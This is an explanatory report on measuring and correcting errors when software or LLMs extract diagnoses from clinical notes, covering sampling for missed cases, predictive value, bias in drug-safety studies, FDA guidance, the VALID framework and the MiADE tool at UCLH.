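A team can use its time better by reading more records from patients who are likely to be missed cases, such as unflagged patients whose notes contain a very broad keyword, who take a relevant drug or who have had an abnormal test result.

Suppose 4,000 of the 99,000 unflagged patients in the earlier example have at least one of these clues. The team reads 1,000 of their records and finds 20 misses. It also reads 1,000 records from the 95,000 patients with none of the clues and finds no misses. Each record in the first group represents four patients, so the team estimates 80 misses and a sensitivity of 900 / 980, or 92%.

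If the patients without a clue include only about ten misses, a simple random sample would need about 7,000 records to estimate the total number of misses as well as this design does with 2,000.

Without the weights, the sensitivity estimate would be badly wrong. The pooled sample has 20 misses in 2,000 records, or 1%. Applying that rate to all 99,000 unflagged patients would give 990 misses and a sensitivity of 48%.

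The team also has to read some records from the patients without a clue. If it finds no misses in 1,000 of them, the rule of three still allows up to 285 misses in that group. Added to the estimated 80, these would lower sensitivity to 71%. Oversampling therefore improves the estimate of sensitivity more than it improves the minimum the team can guarantee. For the most precise estimate, the team should divide its reading among the groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation (Neyman allocation). In this example, almost two thirds of the 2,000 records should come from the patients without a clue, because there are so many of them.

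Wang and colleagues left out such a group. They tested billing codes for intentional self-harm in 62,129 patients with obesity, using notes from Mass General Brigham as the reference. They screened the notes broadly by searching for 2,681 concepts related to self-harm or suicide.

| Group | Patients | Charts read | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for self-harm | 535 | 265 | 167 | 337 |
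| No code, but a related concept in the notes | 14,260 | 265 | 1 | 54 |
| No code and no related concept | 47,308 | 0 | Assumed none | 0 |
| Suicide according to death records | 26 | 0 | 26 | 26 |

The codes had identified 3 of the 26 suicides, so the estimated sensitivity is 340 / 417, or 82%, with a 95% interval from 49% to 92%. One chart accounts for 54 of the 77 estimated misses.

The assumption about the 47,308 patients could matter just as much. If one in 1,000 of them had harmed themselves, sensitivity would fall to 73%. The screen used MetaMap, so it has the same gaps as any dictionary program, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Such a screen is least reliable for testing a rule-based system, because both may miss the same cases.

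The team also tested a way to stop reading early. They read charts in batches of ten and planned to stop once it was clear whether the codes' positive predictive value was above or below 75%. They reached that point after 120 charts, when the estimate was 60%. Reading all 530 charts changed the estimate only to 63%. But at 120 charts, the estimate of sensitivity was 93%, with an interval from 21% to 94%. A team that cares about missed cases needs a stopping rule based on sensitivity.

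Oversampling helps little if the clues are weak. Tang and colleagues divided unflagged patients into five groups by predicted risk, read a small random sample first, and moved more of the remaining reading to the high-risk groups if that seemed worthwhile. In their simulations, typical errors fell by about 4% when risk was strongly linked to misses. In the breast cancer data, the method brought no consistent gain, and even a perfect choice of charts would have reduced the variance by only 7% to 19%. Oversampling helped much more in the invented example because almost nine tenths of the misses were in the 4% of records identified by the clues.

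### Prevalence and predictive value

Positive predictive value can fall steeply as a condition becomes rarer. Ford and colleagues give the example of a program with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 97%. At a prevalence of 1%, only a quarter of the patients it flags have the condition. The table extends their example to other prevalences, with 10,000 patients in each row.

| Prevalence | Cases found | False positives | Positive predictive value |
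|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 150 | 97% |
| 10% | 980 | 270 | 78% |
| 1% | 98 | 297 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 300 | 3% |

The general formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

To reach a positive predictive value of 90% at 1% prevalence, the program would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

Developers often build a test set in which half the patients have the condition, for example by combining patients from a disease register with an equal number of healthy ones. The program in the table would have a positive predictive value of 97% in such a set, but when a hospital used it, three out of four flagged patients would not have the condition. The team should calculate the predictive value with the formula, using the sensitivity and specificity from the test and the prevalence in the population where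 it will use the program.

When a test set is built from known cases, sensitivity needs no weighting but positive predictive value does. The reverse is true when the test set is built by sampling flagged and unflagged patients. Estimating sensitivity from known cases also takes relatively little checking, since 300 patients from a register provide 300 chances to observe a miss. However, the estimate applies only to the kind of patients who get onto the register, and their notes may state the diagnosis more clearly than most.

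Restricting the population has a similar effect on predictive value. The study of the Australian GP data included only patients aged 40 and over, to have enough cases. The five conditions were about twice as common in this sample as in the whole database, so the positive predictive values were probably higher than they would be for all patients.

### Several notes per patient

If the program produces a list of patients, the team should sample patients and read all the notes the program could have used. Sampling notes instead gives too much influence to people with long records. Patients in Wang and colleagues' study had an average of 46 notes each, with a range of 1 to 512, so a randomly chosen note would be 512 times as likely to come from the patient with the most notes as from a patient with only one.

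Because errors tend to recur across a patient's notes, a sample with several notes per patient also contains less information than its size suggests. A common approximation divides the number of notes by

1 + (k − 1) × ρ,

where k is the number of notes per patient and ρ is the correlation between errors in notes about the same patient. With 300 notes from 30 patients and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, and the sample is worth only about 55 independent notes. If it contained no misses, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 5.5% instead of 1%.

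Reading whole records takes longer, so teams often read only the notes from a limited period. Wang and colleagues had their annotators read notes written within 60 days before or after the relevant code or mention. This suits an event such as self-harm, but it can miss a chronic disease, because a doctor may have written down the diagnosis only once, many years ago.

### Results by condition, note type and patient group

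A program's overall sensitivity can be high even when it fails in one group. During development, Mull and colleagues' search for antibiotics found 2,017 of 2,056 operations with antibiotic treatment, a sensitivity of 98%. But 27 of the 39 misses came from a single hospital, where staff wrote that they had given antibiotics without naming the drug. Separate results for each of the 38 hospitals would have made this obvious.

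Results by document type can show what needs fixing. In the later validation sample, 39 of the 40 misses occurred because the drug's name was only on paper that staff had scanned into the record, so a longer list of drug names would not have recovered any of them.

Differences between conditions are easy to overlook if a team reports accuracy. In the 471 brain scan reports that Vishwanathan and colleagues had checked, accuracy was at least 96.6% for all five types of finding, but sensitivity ranged from 82% for space-occupying lesions to 100% for white matter damage. The 82% is based on only 22 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 95%.

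Patient groups also need their own samples, for example people with few notes, people from ethnic minorities or those whose first language differs from their doctor's. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the 100,000 patients in the earlier example, with 90 correctly flagged cases and 9,900 unflagged patients. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged records would include about 300 from this group. If none of the 300 is a miss, the upper limit on the share of the group's unflagged patients who were missed is 1%, or 99 patients, so sensitivity in this group could be as low as 48%. A sample that shows a sensitivity of 90% overall therefore cannot rule out that the program misses half the cases in this group. To rule that out, the team has to read more of the group's records and then give those records less weight when it calculates the overall figure.

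## What missed cases do to research, and what regulators and journals ask for

Once a team has estimated a program's sensitivity and specificity, it can work out how the program's errors affect a study. Missed cases lower the count of patients with a disease. They can also distort a comparison between two treatments or two hospitals, in a direction that depends on whose cases the program misses.

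### Correcting a prevalence

The patients whom a program flags are the true cases it finds plus its false positives, so

observed prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence).

The table applies this to an invented program with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. All figures are shares of the whole population.

| True prevalence | True cases found | False positives | Observed prevalence |
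|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.0% | 0.80% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 0.90% | 8.9% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 0.95% | 4.95% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.99% | 1.79% |

The program makes common conditions look rarer than they are and a rare condition look almost twice as common as it really is. At a prevalence of 5%, its errors cancel out and the total is almost exactly right, even though the program has missed a fifth of the cases and about a fifth of the patients on its list don't have the condition. A plausible prevalence is therefore weak evidence that a list is accurate.

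Rearranging the formula gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

true prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the observed 8.9%, this is (0.089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.079 / 0.79, or 10%.

For rare conditions, the estimated true prevalence depends heavily on the specificity the team uses. If the observed prevalence is 1.79%, a specificity of 99% gives an estimate of 1.0%. The estimate rises to 1.6% at a specificity of 99.5%, falls to 0.4% at 98.5%, and is below zero at 98%. To measure a specificity of 99% to within half a percentage point, the team would have to label the records of about 1,500 people without the condition.

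For more common conditions, uncertainty about sensitivity usually matters more. Tang and colleagues simulated small audits, in which estimates of sensitivity mostly fell between 45% and 87%. If a program flags 5% of patients and has no false positives, the true prevalence would be 11.1% at 45% sensitivity and 5.7% at 87%.

The correction also changes only the total and doesn't identify the patients the program missed, so it doesn't help a study that needs to follow them up.

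### Comparing two groups

Many studies compare the risk of an outcome in two groups. The risk ratio is one risk divided by the other, and the risk difference is one risk minus the other. Suppose a side effect occurs in 10% of patients on drug A and 5% of patients on drug B. The table shows what a study would find if it used an imperfect program to detect the side effect.

| Sensitivity, drug A | Sensitivity, drug B | Specificity | Observed risks | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
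|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% and 5.0% | 2.00 | 5.0 points |
| 70% | 70% | 100% | 7.0% and 3.5% | 2.00 | 3.5 points |
| 70% | 70% | 98% | 8.8% and 5.4% | 1.63 | 3.4 points |
| 70% | 90% | 100% | 7.0% and 4.5% | 1.56 | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 70% | 100% | 9.0% and 3.5% | 2.57 | 5.5 points |

If the program produces no false positives and misses the same share of cases in both groups, the risk ratio is still correct. But the risk difference shrinks, so the study would understate how many patients the drug harms. Even a few false positives pull the ratio towards 1, because they add a similar number of false cases to each group.

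The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concludes in its *Real-World Data* guidance (2024) that very high specificity may matter more than high sensitivity for a study that estimates a risk ratio. Missed cases still make the estimate less precise. At a sensitivity of 70%, the study needs about 43% more patients to observe the same number of events.

This reassurance disappears when sensitivity differs between the groups. With no false positives,

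observed risk ratio = true risk ratio × (sensitivity in group A / sensitivity in group B).

If the system finds 70% of cases among patients taking drug A and 90% among those taking drug B, a true risk ratio of 2 appears as 1.56. If the sensitivities are swapped, it appears as 2.57. If the two drugs were equally safe, the original sensitivities would give a ratio of 0.78, and drug A would seem to protect patients. Epidemiologists call errors that differ between the groups differential misclassification.

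### When documentation differs between groups

Even if a program treats every note the same way, its sensitivity can be higher in one group than in another, because one group may have more notes or clearer ones. Suppose a new drug requires an extra check-up, so doctors mention a side effect in two notes for each affected patient on the new drug but in only one for each on the old drug. If the program has a 60% chance of finding each mention, independently of the others, it detects 84% of the cases on the new drug and 60% of those on the old one. If the true risk is 5% for both drugs, the observed risks are 4.2% and 3.0%, and the new drug appears to carry a 40% higher risk.

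Differences between hospitals can have the same effect. VTExt, the Boston program for symptoms of blood clots, found at most about two thirds of the relevant sentences at two outside hospital systems. In the invented example below, a program has a sensitivity of 90% at hospital A and 60% at hospital B, with no false positives. The true risk is 5% for everyone, but hospital A uses a new drug more widely.

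| | Flagged, new drug | Flagged, old drug | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 360 of 8,000 (4.5%) | 90 of 2,000 (4.5%) | 1.00 |
| Hospital B | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 240 of 8,000 (3.0%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 420 of 10,000 (4.2%) | 330 of 10,000 (3.3%) | 1.27 |

Comparing patients only with others at the same hospital removes this bias, but it doesn't help if documentation depends on the treatment itself. The FDA gives the example of a doctor who both prescribes a drug and records its effects. The doctor may watch for side effects more closely because they know which treatment the patient receives.

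### Missed diagnoses and risk adjustment

Researchers also use diagnoses to make comparisons fair. A hospital with sicker patients will have more deaths even if its care is just as good, so the comparison has to adjust for the diseases patients already had. If many of those diseases are missing from the data, the adjustment does little.

Suppose that at each of two hospitals, 20% of patients with heart failure die and 5% of other patients die. At the first hospital 40% of patients have heart failure, and at the second 20% do, so overall mortality is 11% and 8%. With complete data, comparing patients with and without heart failure separately would show no difference between the hospitals. But if the data record only 23% of the heart failure cases, mortality among patients with no recorded heart failure is 10.1% at the first hospital and 7.4% at the second, so the first still looks much worse.

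Daskivich and colleagues (2018), in *Electronic Health Record Problem Lists*, studied 1,596 men diagnosed with prostate cancer between 1998 and 2004 at two veterans' medical centres in southern California. They compared the men's problem lists with diagnoses they found by reading the notes by hand. The lists captured 46% of diabetes cases, 23% of heart failure cases and 8% of heart attacks. Specificity was above 94% for every condition.

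They then calculated each man's Charlson score, which gives points for serious diseases, once from the notes and once from the problem list. The table shows the share of men who died of something other than prostate cancer within ten years.

| Charlson score | Score from the notes | Score from the problem list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 55% |
| 1 | 57% | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 or more | 83% | 58% |

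Only the scores from the notes predicted death. The problem-list scores most likely failed to do so because many men who scored 0 had serious diseases that were missing from their lists, which raised that group's mortality from 41% to 55%.

This is good evidence that missed diagnoses can ruin a risk score, but the problem lists are more than 20 years old, and lists elsewhere may be better. The study also doesn't show that software would do as well as people, since Daskivich and colleagues read the notes themselves. When a second reader scored a random 5% of the men, the two readers gave the same score in only 77.5% of cases (kappa 0.67).

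In the Finnish study *Identifying health conditions in older adults in textual health records*, Lin, Kuukka and colleagues (2025) used software to search 10.6 million entries in the notes of 102,525 patients for falls and incontinence, and compared the results with diagnosis codes. They calculated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly people with and without a condition die, with 1 meaning no difference.

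| | Patients found in text | Patients found by codes | Hazard ratio, text | Hazard ratio, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 31,987 | 4,090 | 1.31 | 1.04 |
| Incontinence | 7,059 | 3,873 | 1.99 | 0.65 |

In the coded data, older people with incontinence were less likely to die than others of the same age and sex. This is implausible and probably reflects who receives a code. Women made up 79% of the patients with a code for incontinence but only 57% of those the software found. Younger or healthier patients may also be more likely to seek treatment for incontinence and so receive a code.

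The results from the text are more plausible but not necessarily correct. The software found only 31% of the patients who had a code for incontinence. Its sensitivity in testing was 84%, but Lin and colleagues measured this on entries they had selected by keyword, so the figure leaves out any patient whose notes used other words. Neither the codes nor the software's output is a reference standard, so the true hazard ratio could differ from both estimates.

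### Missed outcomes in a drug safety study

The asthma drug montelukast has carried the FDA's most prominent type of warning since 2020 because of reports of suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric effects. In *Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation*, Jaffe, Berliner and colleagues (2026) compared patients who started montelukast with patients who started inhaled steroids. They ran the analysis three times on a cohort of 109,076 people with asthma, each time adding a source of data and pairing patients on the two drugs who had similar characteristics.

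| Data | Patients with an event, montelukast | Patients with an event, steroids | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | 47.6% | 45.3% | 1.08 (1.05 to 1.11) |
| Claims and structured records | 51.2% | 50.2% | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.06) |
| Claims, structured records and notes | 67.4% | 67.3% | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.03) |

Adding the notes roughly doubled the share of patients with recorded self-harm or suicidal thoughts, from 4.6% to 8.9%. It also removed most of the small apparent increase in risk from montelukast.

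Unequal sensitivity could explain this change. If the most complete data are correct, the claims data detected about 71% of the patients with events in the montelukast group and 67% in the steroid group. That difference alone would produce a risk ratio of 1.05 between two equally safe drugs.

Another explanation is that the notes also gave the researchers more information about patients' earlier health, so the pairs in the last analysis were probably better matched. False positives could also have pulled the ratio towards 1, because a single mention in a note counted as an event. Jaffe and colleagues tried to limit these by excluding events that a note described only as possible, and they report an error rate of 2% or less. They could have separated these explanations by adding the notes to the outcomes and to the patient characteristics one at a time.

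The notes themselves may also have introduced bias. Jaffe and colleagues point out that the warning on montelukast, or parents' worries about steroids, could affect which symptoms people report. About 40% of patients had no notes with relevant information, although adjusting for this made no clear difference.

### Quantitative bias analysis

A team that suspects that error rates differ between groups can use quantitative bias analysis to calculate how much this would affect the results. The simplest form applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each group separately. If a study observes risks of 7.0% in one group and 4.5% in the other, with sensitivities of 70% and 90% and no false positives, the corrected risks are 7.0% / 0.7 = 10% and 4.5% / 0.9 = 5%.

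The team usually knows the sensitivities only roughly, so it repeats the calculation for a range of values. The table shows the results for the same study, where the observed risk ratio was 1.56.

| | Drug B: 60% | Drug B: 75% | Drug B: 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A: 60% | 1.56 | 1.94 | 2.33 |
| Drug A: 75% | 1.24 | 1.56 | 1.87 |
| Drug A: 90% | 1.04 | 1.30 | 1.56 |

Only the combination of 90% and 60% sensitivity comes close to explaining the whole result. If the team can show that the two groups' sensitivities differ by less than that, it can conclude that missed cases alone did not create the association. False positives need the same analysis. If sensitivity was equal in both groups and the program wrongly flagged 1% of unaffected patients in each, the corrected ratio would be 1.71.

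A more elaborate version draws the sensitivities and specificities at random from plausible ranges and corrects the result, thousands of times. The spread of the corrected results shows how uncertain the answer is. In every version, the result is only as reliable as the ranges, and a team that takes them from another hospital assumes that the program makes the same errors at both hospitals.

### Combining hand labels with automatic ones

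A team with its own hand-labelled sample can correct a result without estimating sensitivity and specificity first. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain a method for this that dates from 2023. For a prevalence, the formula is

estimate = share flagged among unlabelled patients + (share of cases − share flagged) among labelled patients.

Suppose a program flags 8% of 100,000 patients, and annotators label a random sample of 1,000 others. In the sample, the program correctly flags 75 patients, wrongly flags 5 and misses 25 cases. It therefore flags 80 patients, while the annotators find 100 cases. The difference is 2% of the sample, so adding 2 percentage points to the original 8% gives an estimated prevalence of 10%.

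The 1,000 hand-labeled patients would also give an estimate of 10% by themselves, but with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1%–11.9%. Prediction-powered inference uses the program's output to narrow the interval to 8.9%–11.1%. Annotators would have to label about 3,000 patients to get an interval that narrow from hand labels alone.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of hand labels needed falls by about R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between the program's output and the true labels. In this example R² is 0.68, so the team needs about a third as many labels.

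For rare conditions, the saving can disappear. The program from the previous section with 98% sensitivity and 97% specificity has an R² of only 0.24 at a prevalence of 1%, because most of the patients it flags are false positives. The original formula would then give an estimate with about three times the variance of one based on the hand labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the program's output a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how informative it is. With large enough samples, its estimate is at least as precise as one based on the hand labels alone.

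Song and colleagues list three assumptions:

- **The labelled patients are a random sample of the population.** If the team labelled only patients whose records were easy to obtain, the correction may not apply to the rest. When the chance of being in the sample varies but the team knows it, versions of the method with weights can deal with this.
- **The program did not learn from the labelled patients.** Otherwise it makes fewer errors on them than on everyone else, the correction is too small and the confidence interval is too narrow. The same applies to a rule-based system that developers have tuned on those notes.
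- **The program has the information it needs for every patient.** A hospital that supplies scanned letters instead of text would violate this.

The first two assumptions are largely impossible to test from the data, so the team has to design the study to ensure that they hold. The method does not assume that the program is accurate, because a poor program makes the interval wider without making it wrong. Errors in the hand labels matter because the correction relies on those labels.

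To compare two treatments, the team can label a random sample from each group and correct each risk separately. This removes the bias from unequal sensitivity, provided the annotators judge both groups by the same standard. Ideally, the annotators do not know which treatment a patient received.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's guidance is for companies whose studies use health records or insurance claims to support a decision about a medicine's safety or effectiveness. It covers drugs and biological products such as vaccines, but not medical devices. It is not legally binding, and companies may take another approach that satisfies the law. But they have a strong reason to follow the guidance, because the FDA will judge their studies.

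In its July 2024 guidance, the FDA does not endorse any particular AI technology for reading free text. If a company uses one, the study protocol should specify the program's assumptions and parameters, the data used to build it, whether experts supervised its training, and the measures used to validate it. The guidance has no separate advice on LLMs, so it doesn't address problems such as a change of prompt or model version.

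The company should give each condition a conceptual definition, which states what the condition is in medical terms, and an operational definition, which states how the study will find it in the data. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the conceptual definition might require a sudden onset and specific skin, heart or breathing symptoms. The operational definition might be a set of codes, a program that reads notes, or both.

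The company can then validate the operational definition in three main ways. It can check every patient against the reference standard, check everyone the definition flags (or everyone it doesn't), or measure the definition's accuracy in a sample. The FDA considers checking every patient the most rigorous but accepts that it is often impractical. A sample should be large enough and representative of the study population. If the company relies on an earlier validation study, that study should ideally have used the same data source and similar patients.

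The guidance sets no minimum for sensitivity or any other measure. How much validation a study needs depends on how much certainty the decision requires and how errors would affect the result. Positive predictive value may be enough if the company has good reason to think it has missed very few cases. For common outcomes, the FDA considers positive predictive value inadequate by itself, because there are likely to be many missed cases and many false positives. For rare outcomes, one option is to use a broad definition that misses few cases and then check every patient it flags.

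The FDA also recommends quantitative bias analysis, either before a study, to see whether the data are good enough, or afterwards, to interpret the result. The protocol should state in advance which measures the analysis will use and how the company will obtain them. Errors that are the same in both groups usually pull a result towards no difference, but the FDA warns that if errors in recording the treatment and the outcome are linked, they can create an association that doesn't exist. The company may then have to measure accuracy separately in each treatment group.

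### Documentation between the hospital and the researcher

A company can describe its data in this way only if it knows how others have processed them. D'Ambrosio, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Curation Best Practices and Innovations for Real-World Evidence* that companies often don't know this. Their white paper comes from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy in the United States and draws on a year of meetings with experts and industry. Its funders include Pfizer, Merck and other drug companies that would benefit from clear and workable rules.

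Health records may pass through a hospital, a software supplier, a data company and a drug company before anyone analyses them. Each may clean, recode or remove data for its own purposes, and legal or technical barriers can prevent later users from seeing these changes. Even a field as simple as the time of a laboratory result can become unclear, because it may refer to when staff took the sample, when the laboratory analysed it or when the result appeared in the record.

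A researcher using extracted diagnoses may be unable to tell whether a diagnosis is absent because the patient never had the condition, because the program missed it or because someone removed the document that contained it. D'Ambrosio and colleagues want data suppliers to keep records that would let an auditor trace each item to its source. They also report that few organisations have adopted standard quality measures for health record data. The paper is based on consultation, so it is better evidence of what the industry finds difficult than of which remedies work.

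### The VALID framework

Flatiron Health, which sells data from cancer patients' records to drug companies and other researchers, has published its own method for testing LLM-extracted data. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, called the VALID framework, and Flatiron Health (2026) announced the framework's publication in a cancer informatics journal in March 2026. Roche bought Flatiron in 2018 for about $2 billion, according to *Development and Validation of ML-DQA* (2022).

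VALID has three parts:

1. **Accuracy of each item.** The team compares the LLM's output with that of expert readers, item by item.
2. **Verification checks.** Software looks for contradictory or implausible data, such as a treatment that starts before the diagnosis.
3. **Replication.** The team runs the same analysis on the LLM's data and on data that people extracted, or compares the results with an outside standard.

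The team can also calculate the results separately for different patient groups to look for bias. The second and third parts exist because a dataset can be unusable even if each item looks accurate. Flatiron Health's *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* explains that a date off by only a few days can put events in the wrong order. It also acknowledges that one purpose of the framework is to assure clients that the data are fit for use.

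Ward, Qian and colleagues applied VALID to data from 373,524 patients in *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, presented in May 2026. To check the accuracy of each item, two people independently read the records of 349 to 500 patients.

| Part of VALID | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | F-score for first diagnosis and its date | 2.1% lower for the LLM than for people |
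| Accuracy | F-score for spread of the cancer and its date | 2.1% lower |
| Accuracy | F-score for whether the cancer responds to hormone treatment | 0.5% lower |
| Verification | Patients with more than one line of treatment while metastatic cancer still responded to hormone treatment | 3.3% higher in the LLM's data |
| Replication | Median survival, one group of drugs | 25.3 months (LLM), 24.4 months (people) |
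| Replication | Median survival, another group of drugs | 15.8 months (LLM), 15.9 months (people) |

On these measures, the LLM was almost as accurate as trained readers. It also selected the patients for the dataset, but Ward and colleagues do not report what share of all prostate cancer patients it found. Their F-scores combine missed items with wrong ones, so they don't show how many items the LLM missed.

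Similar survival is also weak evidence that few patients are missing. If the LLM had missed 30% of patients at random, median survival would hardly change, just as a risk ratio stays the same when a program misses the same share of cases in both groups. Replication would reveal missed patients only if they lived much longer or died much sooner than the rest. All five researchers work for Flatiron Health, so a test by an outside group would be more convincing.

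### Reporting guidelines

Readers can judge the effect of missed cases only if a paper describes how the researchers found their patients. But fewer than half of the studies examined in *Machine learning-enabled systematic review on coded healthcare data in heart failure research* described how the researchers built or linked their datasets or which coding systems they used.

RECORD, a 2015 checklist for studies that use routinely collected health data, extends STROBE, a general checklist for observational research. Under RECORD, authors should list all the codes and algorithms they used to select patients and to classify treatments, outcomes and other characteristics. They should cite any published validation of these codes and algorithms, and report in full the methods and results of any validation they haven't published elsewhere. They should also discuss how misclassification could have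 affected their findings.

The montelukast study shows why the request for validation results is useful. Jaffe and colleagues followed STROBE but cite unpublished data for the accuracy of their text extraction. Readers can't do their own bias analysis without the sensitivity and specificity for each outcome, ideally in each treatment group.

TRIPOD-LLM, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, covers research that develops or tests LLMs in health care. It has 19 main items and is meant to be updated as the technology changes. The items to report include the exact model and version, the prompts and settings, who annotated the reference data, what instructions the annotators had, and how well they agreed. A study that uses an LLM to find patients and then compares their treatments would need items from both RECORD and TRIPOD-LLM, because RECORD predates LLMs and TRIPOD-LLM is mainly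 about the model's performance.

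## Using extracted diagnoses in patient care: local testing, clinician checks and monitoring

An error that barely changes a research result can still harm a patient. Before a hospital uses extracted diagnoses in care, it has to decide which errors it can accept, test the program on its own notes and plan how to detect any fall in accuracy. Clinicians can catch some errors by checking the output, but rejecting a false diagnosis is much easier than noticing a missing one.

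### How the use changes the balance of errors

Everyone who later treats a patient uses the problem list. If kidney disease is missing from it, a doctor may prescribe a drug that damages the kidneys. A false entry can lead to unnecessary tests or rule out a suitable treatment, and clinicians may copy it from note to note for years. But if a clinician checks each suggestion before it enters the list, rejecting a false one usually takes only a few seconds.

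An alert based on extracted diagnoses might warn a doctor who is about to prescribe ibuprofen to someone with kidney disease. If the extraction program has missed the kidney disease, the doctor gets no warning. If it has recorded kidney disease in a patient who doesn't have it, the doctor gets a needless alert, and doctors who see many of these may start dismissing correct alerts too.

A disease register can trigger recall, for example by inviting everyone with diabetes to eye screening. A patient missing from the register gets no invitation and may lose sight from damage that screening would have found. If the register wrongly includes someone, they get an unnecessary letter, and staff can correct the mistake at the first appointment.

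A screen for trial recruitment gives research staff a list of candidates to check, so false positives waste their time. A missed patient loses the chance to take part but still receives the usual care. If the disease is common, the trial can fill its places with other people, but each missed patient matters much more if the disease is rare.

Systems A and B, the two invented programs from the first section, show how this affects the choice of program. A misses 30 of 100 patients with the condition and produces 5 false positives, while B misses 10 and produces 35. If a miss does m times as much harm as a false positive, the total harm is 30m + 5 for A and 10m + 35 for B, so B is better whenever m is above 1.5. The values of m in the table are invented.

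| Use | Harm of a miss (m) | Total harm, A | Total harm, B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial recruitment, common disease | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | A |
| Alert about a minor drug interaction | 1 | 35 | 45 | A |
| Problem list, each suggestion checked | 3 | 95 | 65 | B |
| Register that triggers recall | 20 | 605 | 235 | B |

The value of m can also vary within one use. An alert about a potentially fatal drug reaction could justify many more false alarms, while a problem list that the program fills in without anyone checking it needs much higher precision. If a hospital extracts one list and reuses it for all four purposes, the balance will therefore be wrong for some of them.

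### How MiADE suggests diagnoses

MiADE, the program at University College London Hospitals (UCLH), leaves the final decision to the clinician. Jiang-Kells and colleagues describe how it works with Epic, the hospital's record system:

1. The clinician writes a note and presses a button to request suggestions when saving it.
2. Epic sends the note to a server on the hospital's internal network.
3. MiADE looks for headings such as "Problem list" or "Diagnoses", finds the conditions under them and links them to SNOMED CT codes.
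4. It checks the context and removes duplicates and irrelevant items.
5. Epic displays the suggestions beside the original note, and the clinician accepts or rejects them. A suggestion enters the patient's record only if the clinician accepts it.

Clinicians can also ignore the button and enter diagnoses in the usual way.

The program ignores prose because it had trouble interpreting context there. For example, Jiang-Kells and colleagues say it might extract "lung cancer" from "abnormalities found in lung, cancer not detected". The first live version still returned up to one item from outside the headed sections, and it suggested symptoms as well as diagnoses. After a focus group with clinicians a month into the trial, the team limited suggestions to diagnoses under a relevant heading.

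*Clinical evaluation of MiADE* (McErlean, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians accepted 192 of 850 suggestions (22.6%) before this change and 309 of 420 (73.6%) after it. Unaccepted suggestions fell from 658 to 111. The new filter probably made the suggestions more useful, but the average number of weekly users had already fallen from 5.6 in the first five weeks to 1.4 afterwards. Those who continued may have been the clinicians who liked the tool most or whose notes suited it best.

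The acceptance rate also resembles a positive predictive value, so it doesn't show how many diagnoses MiADE missed. MiADE no longer suggests diagnoses that appear only in a sentence. Clinicians can avoid this by writing diagnoses under a heading, but only if they know that the program needs one.

### Hazard workshops and the safety case

Before launch, the team tested MiADE in a copy of Epic that contained no real patient data. They also held hazard workshops, in which clinicians, health informaticians and software engineers discussed what could go wrong, and recorded the risks in a hazard log. The risks fell into three groups:

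- **Software failure.** MiADE might crash or leak data.
- **Effects on the record system.** Connecting MiADE might expose faults in a part of Epic that the hospital had not used before.
- **Changes in clinicians' behaviour.** Clinicians might accept suggestions without checking them properly.

The team then wrote a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. After the hospital's clinical safety committee reviewed it, the hospital approved a study with up to 100 users. The team had also designed MiADE to extract medications and allergies, but left these out of the live version because of unresolved problems with the connection to Epic.

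The third group of risks concerns false suggestions. Clinicians could also stop entering diagnoses by hand because they expect the program to find them. The hazard log should list that risk separately, because checking the suggestions more carefully would not reduce it.

### The first year of live use

MiADE became available to all trial users on 26 February 2024. By 8 May it had processed 1,645 documents, and clinicians had added 317 of its suggestions to the records of 111 patients, about one suggestion for every five documents. Many notes contain no new diagnosis, so this rate doesn't show that MiADE missed diagnoses.

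Over the full year, only 24 of the 85 clinicians in the study used MiADE, and they accepted 501 suggestions. McErlean and colleagues compared the diagnoses recorded at 12,309 outpatient visits before and after the launch. After allowing for differences between clinicians and changes over time, they estimated that clinicians recorded 23.7% more diagnoses per visit once MiADE was available. They acknowledge that the study had no control group, so something else may have caused the increase.

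The figures for clinicians who had access to MiADE but never used it suggest that something else did cause much of it.

| Outpatient clinicians | Diagnoses per visit, before | Diagnoses per visit, after | Visits with any diagnosis, before | Visits with any diagnosis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used MiADE (14) | 0.81 | 1.03 | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| Had access but did not use it (26) | 0.60 | 0.81 | 41.0% | 40.1% |

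Diagnoses per visit rose by almost the same amount in both groups. The users entered 429 diagnoses through MiADE, about 0.13 per visit. Even if they would have entered none of these by hand, MiADE accounts for at most slightly more than half of their increase. The share of visits with at least one diagnosis is better evidence of a benefit, because it rose only among users. But clinicians chose whether to use the tool, and the users had recorded more diagnoses from the start.

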